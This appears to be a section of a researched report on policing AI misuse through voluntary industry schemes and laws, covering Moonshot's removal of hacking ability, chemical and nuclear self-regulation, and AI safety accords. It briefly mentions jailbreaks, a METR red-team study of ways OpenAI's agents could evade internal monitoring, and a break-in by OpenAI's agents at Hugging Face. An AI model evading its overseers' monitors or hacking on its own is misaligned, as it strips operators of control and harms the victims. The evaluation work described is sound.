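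OpenAI was much quicker to mark images than text. It began attaching signed labels to images in 2024, then added an invisible watermark in May 2026 and released a public tool that checks for both, according to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026). In 2024, it said that images and audio posed greater risks than text. That may be true, but fewer customers probably need to hide that an image came from AI, so marking images also costs OpenAI less business.

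### Why Moonshot removed hacking material

Moonshot, a Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own apps and API in October 2026 and published the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, on 4 November. This makes the model open-weight, meaning that anyone can download it, run it on their own computers and modify it. Moonshot can close an account on its own service, but it can't recall downloaded copies or see what people do with them. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) notes that the developer also has less ability to restrict access or update the safeguards.

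Moonshot therefore had to do most of its policing before publishing the weights. It found that the model was getting better at hacking as training continued, although no one had intended this. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the ability came from security material in the general training data and from security tasks in a later stage of training. Moonshot removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

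It then gave the model recently disclosed flaws in real software and tested whether it could exploit them within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
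| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it reversed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, so Moonshot still released a model far better at hacking than K3.

Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", which is a narrower aim than making the model harmless. The removal made a difference by that standard, because it put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's model instead of above it. Moonshot also argues that open models help defenders, for example by letting organisations check old software that rarely gets a security review.

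The decision is some evidence that developers protect outsiders voluntarily. Moonshot gave up a score it could have advertised, and it published the comparison. But it had to give up little that customers wanted, since the released model scored within a point of Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test.

Moonshot also had political reasons to be careful. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, British and American government testers had found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't block hacking requests. China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools a week before the new release. Moonshot must have removed the material before the proposal, but it may have expected such rules.

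### Moving to another model

If one developer bans a user, that user can go to another, much as scam ads that Meta blocked in Taiwan appeared in other countries. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that the people OpenAI investigates may use different AI models at different stages of their work. The dating-app studio was already doing this, using Claude for conversation and other companies' models for pictures and for suggesting replies to its human workers.

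Suppose five developers sell models that are good enough for a particular scam, and each has a 90% chance of catching the scammer. If their chances are independent, a scammer who tries all five has a 41% chance of finding at least one that doesn't catch him. Developers can lower that chance by sharing what they know about banned users, as Anthropic and OpenAI say they do. But if one of the five models has open weights, he can run it himself without any developer monitoring him. He can also avoid watermarking its text, because whoever runs the model controls how it chooses words.

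For misuse that is hardest to carry out, however, the alternatives may be worse than the model a banned user has lost. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. A hacker banned from the best closed models may have to wait some months for an open model that can do the same work. During that time, software makers can use the stronger models to find and fix flaws in their products. The delay does not stop fake dating profiles, because models that anyone can download already write them well enough.

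## Voluntary schemes across an industry

A developer that bans a scammer achieves little if its competitors will serve him. Competitors can try to fix this by jointly pledging to police themselves, and AI companies have signed several such pledges since 2023. But each company still has a reason to leave the work to the others.

### The free-rider problem

Suppose ten companies sell similar products, and each can spend $10 million a year on policing. Each company that does so improves the whole industry's reputation, which brings in $30 million of extra sales. Customers can't tell the companies apart, so each of the ten gets $3 million of that, even if it spent nothing.

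If all ten pay, each receives $30 million and ends up $20 million ahead. If one stops paying, it saves $10 million and loses only $3 million in sales, so it ends up $27 million ahead. Every company faces the same choice, and if they all stop, none of them gets anything. Economists call this free riding. A chess site largely avoids the problem because players who are fed up with cheats leave that site rather than online chess in general, so the site keeps most of the benefit of its own policing.

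A penalty can make companies keep their promise to police cheating. A company gains $7 million by stopping, so a fine above that amount would deter it if it were sure to be caught. If inspectors catch only half of the companies that stop, the fine has to exceed $14 million. A very large company may pay for policing without any threat of a fine. If it received 40% of the benefit, its share would be $12 million, more than the policing costs.

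Companies can also stay out of the scheme. Nash points out that a company benefits from a trade association's lobbying whether or not it joins. Some companies join but do little, which economists call moral hazard. Others join because they have a bad record and membership makes them look respectable, which is called adverse selection. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, treats both as threats to any industry that regulates itself.

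### Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so no company could repair its reputation alone. In 1989 the industry's main trade association in the United States created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

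The programme's codes covered more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could choose by how much, and might have complied by using less paper in its offices. Companies assessed their own progress, and nobody outside had to check. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had never done so.

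King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked anyway. Some scholars thought it could, because members would shame laggards, absorb new values and learn from one another. The test had four steps:

1. King and Lenox collected the toxic emissions that American factories reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. The data covered 3,606 chemical factories belonging to about 1,500 companies. Between 130 and 160 of the companies were members, and they owned about a third of the factories.
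2. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol.
3. For each branch of the industry and each year, they estimated how much a factory of a given size would normally emit, then measured how far each factory was above or below that.
4. They averaged the results for each company and compared how quickly members and non-members improved, allowing for differences such as size and how well known the company was.

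Members polluted more than other companies of similar size in the same business, which fits adverse selection. In the main analysis, they also improved more slowly than non-members. A stricter analysis, which compared each company with itself over time, found no clear difference, but it relied on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about saying that membership slowed improvement, and more confident that it didn't speed it up.

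After the programme began, members kept improving at their old pace while non-members sped up. King and Lenox suggest the programme may have drawn public pressure towards companies outside it. Without non-members to compare, the programme would have looked like a success, because the industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period and the yearly improvement was faster after the programme began.

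The study's models explained little of the variation between companies, and members may have looked dirtier at the start because they reported their emissions more fully. The study didn't measure accidents, which the codes were also meant to prevent.

The verdict applies to the programme's early years. By 2002 the industry had replaced the codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a government report that credited the research with helping to improve Responsible Care, and concludes that successful schemes usually rely on outside pressure and often have third parties check compliance.

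### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The title of Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) refers to the risk they shared. A serious accident at one plant could turn the public against every operator, so each had a strong interest in how the others ran their plants.

INPO sends teams that include staff from other operators to inspect each plant. The operators' chief executives learn how the plants compare and can press a colleague whose plant does badly. A poor assessment can also raise insurance premiums. Rees judged this self-regulation a surprising success.

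INPO also had a government regulator behind it, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant. Rees called the NRC a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a member, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown.

| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks members | Members check themselves | INPO staff and other operators |
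| Number of companies | 130 to 160 in the study | Fewer |
| Competition between members | Normal | Reduced by government regulation |
| What a poor performer risks | Embarrassment and, in theory, expulsion | Pressure from other chief executives, higher insurance costs and closure |

Rees's conclusion is harder to test than King and Lenox's because every American nuclear operator belongs to INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with members. Plants might have become safer without INPO as the government tightened its rules and operators learned from the accident.

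The NRC may also have been weaker than Rees thought. POGO's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by a watchdog group, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". This makes it harder to say how much of INPO's success depended on the regulator. The complaint doesn't show that the plants were unsafe, however, and the shutdown order shows that the NRC sometimes acted.

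Misuse of one AI developer's models threatens other developers only in some cases. If one company's model helped someone make a biological weapon, governments might restrict every developer. A fake dating app is unlikely to have that effect, so competitors have much less reason to care whether one of them tolerates it.

### Promises to the White House

In 2023 leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) turned the commitments into a scoring rubric and judged each company on what it had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The six highest scorers, all with at least 60%, were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety.

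This looks better than Responsible Care, whose members were dirtier than average, but it doesn't show that membership improved the companies' behaviour. The Forum's members are among the largest and best-known AI developers, so they have the most to gain from the industry's good name and the most staff to write reports. A low score can also mean a company kept a promise without publishing the evidence. The study found that much of the wording was too vague to establish what would count as keeping a commitment, and nobody had set up a way to monitor the companies.

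Some of the same companies signed a second accord on 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI promised to have strong internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to read the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

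Having an auditor is an improvement on 2023 and on early Responsible Care. How much it helps will depend on what the auditor may examine, since ad networks have passed audits that didn't cover whether advertisers paid for bots. The accord followed a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, another AI company. The accord's controls are meant to monitor what models can do and stop them hacking on their own, which is a different problem from customers using them to commit fraud.

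### Sharing warnings

The Frontier Model Forum's members also share information. All of them signed an agreement in March 2025, and the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what it covers:

- flaws in models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards
- threats, such as people trying to break into or manipulate a model
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

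Sharing is easier to sustain than a promise to spend money, because members can use what they receive to protect their own models. If six members each find ten different jailbreaks and share them all, each can fix 60 after finding only ten. But a member that keeps its ten secret can still fix all 60, and it avoids showing competitors where its model is weak, so some temptation to free ride remains.

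In February 2026 the Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and better safety methods, but it didn't count them or show how much misuse they had prevented. The Forum planned to try sharing with other AI companies, which would help because a jailbreak that fails on six companies' models may still work on a seventh's. Publishers share screening tools for a similar reason, since a paper mill can send a rejected paper to another journal.

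The agreement covers misuse by customers, but its examples are weapons and serious cyberattacks, not romance scams or fabricated papers. It commits members to share information, but not to ban the same people. A joint ban would be legally risky because antitrust law limits how far competitors can act together. King and Lenox cited antitrust law as one reason the chemical association rarely punished its members.

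### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the signing of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counts six countries and ten companies as signatories. The version on Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine countries and nine companies. It adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but leaves out the Japanese company Sakana AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral appear on both lists. The United States, China, Google and Meta didn't sign.

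The developers promised to disclose their models' abilities and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control. They also agreed to support outside testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments and companies said they would share warnings about serious incidents and publish test results in a standard format, which would make it easier to compare companies.

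The text gives no deadlines and no common limit on acceptable risk, so a company could put off any of these steps for years without clearly breaking its word. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the Call was too weak. The Responsible Care codes had the same weakness.

Like the Forum's agreement, the Call covers the most dangerous misuse by customers, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also recognises that people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, but only acknowledges that dealing with this is important. Google and Meta had at least signed the White House accord in September. China's developers signed neither, and some of them publish the strongest models that anyone can download.

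### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had gone further than any of these agreements by making a costly promise on its own. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, set out the safeguards a model would need at each level of ability. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time.

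Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. The new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

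Anthropic (2026) gave other reasons in its announcement. It had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, but that didn't prove they were dangerous. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped, and a single company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards for more advanced models. One research group had judged that nobody could yet achieve the highest level of security against theft.

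In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many close observers think Anthropic broke a promise, and that some now consider every AI company's safety commitments worthless. They ask why anyone else should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't keep one.

Anthropic's argument has some force. In the earlier example, a company that is the only one to pay for policing loses $7 million, and one that pauses alone could lose far more because its customers may move to rivals. But a company could use the same argument to justify abandoning any expensive safeguard. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it withdrew the promise before competition had forced it to choose.

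It kept the parts of the policy that cost less, which are also more relevant to policing customers. Since May 2025 it has used classifiers to block help with chemical and biological weapons. It describes these classifiers as affordable and promises to maintain or improve them. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of the original one.

As a partial replacement for the pause, Anthropic says it will follow stricter recommendations if it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. A conditional promise like this avoids the free-rider problem only if someone can verify what the others are doing. Otherwise every company can wait for the rest. Anthropic says the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers.

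### Outsiders with access

Some AI companies now give outsiders internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had access similar to that of Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) described agreements with METR and three other groups. The four groups publish independently, but each works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

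Such access can reveal problems that a company is unlikely to publicize. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (METR, October 2026) describes several ways OpenAI's own AI agents could avoid the company's monitoring, which OpenAI has since extended. These evaluations are closer to INPO's inspections than to Responsible Care's self-assessments, although the companies invited the evaluators and could presumably end the arrangement.

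METR's test concerned agents working inside OpenAI, so it provides little evidence of how well the company catches customers who misuse its models. Evaluators with the same kind of access could measure this by running test accounts and checking a sample of bans for mistakes.

### Laws behind the promises

Several laws now make parts of these promises mandatory. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) sets out the rules in California and New York. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) describes the first state law to require independent audits.

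| Law | What it adds | When |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety plans, protection for whistleblowers, incident reports within 15 days | Since January 2026 |
| EU AI Act | Power for the European Commission to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers | Since August 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety plans, reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 |
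| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large developers | From 2028 |

New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. The EU can fine one up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, August 2026). For a developer with $10 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum is $300 million. If that developer could save $7 million by neglecting its duties, a guaranteed fine of $1 million wouldn't deter it, but a 3% chance of a $300 million fine would, because the expected cost is $9 million.

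The American laws mainly address catastrophic risks. They cover a customer who might use a model to build a weapon, but probably not one who runs a romance scam. The Hugging Face incident was a serious break-in, but California officials said it didn't meet the state's threshold for a mandatory report, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. OpenAI notified the EU, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation.

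EU law does more to address ordinary misuse in one respect, because its requirement to mark AI output could help teachers and editors as well as security agencies. No requirement in the table would make a developer publish how many scammers it misses or how many honest customers it bans.

The laws also concentrate on large developers. New York's applies only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that smaller open models and AI agents need independent incident reporting too. It cites University of Toronto researchers who showed in June 2026 that models running on local computers could power a worm (a program that spreads from one device to another) and adapt its strategy as it spread. No developer would see such an attack in its records, so the first reports would have to come from the victims or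 whoever investigates their computers.
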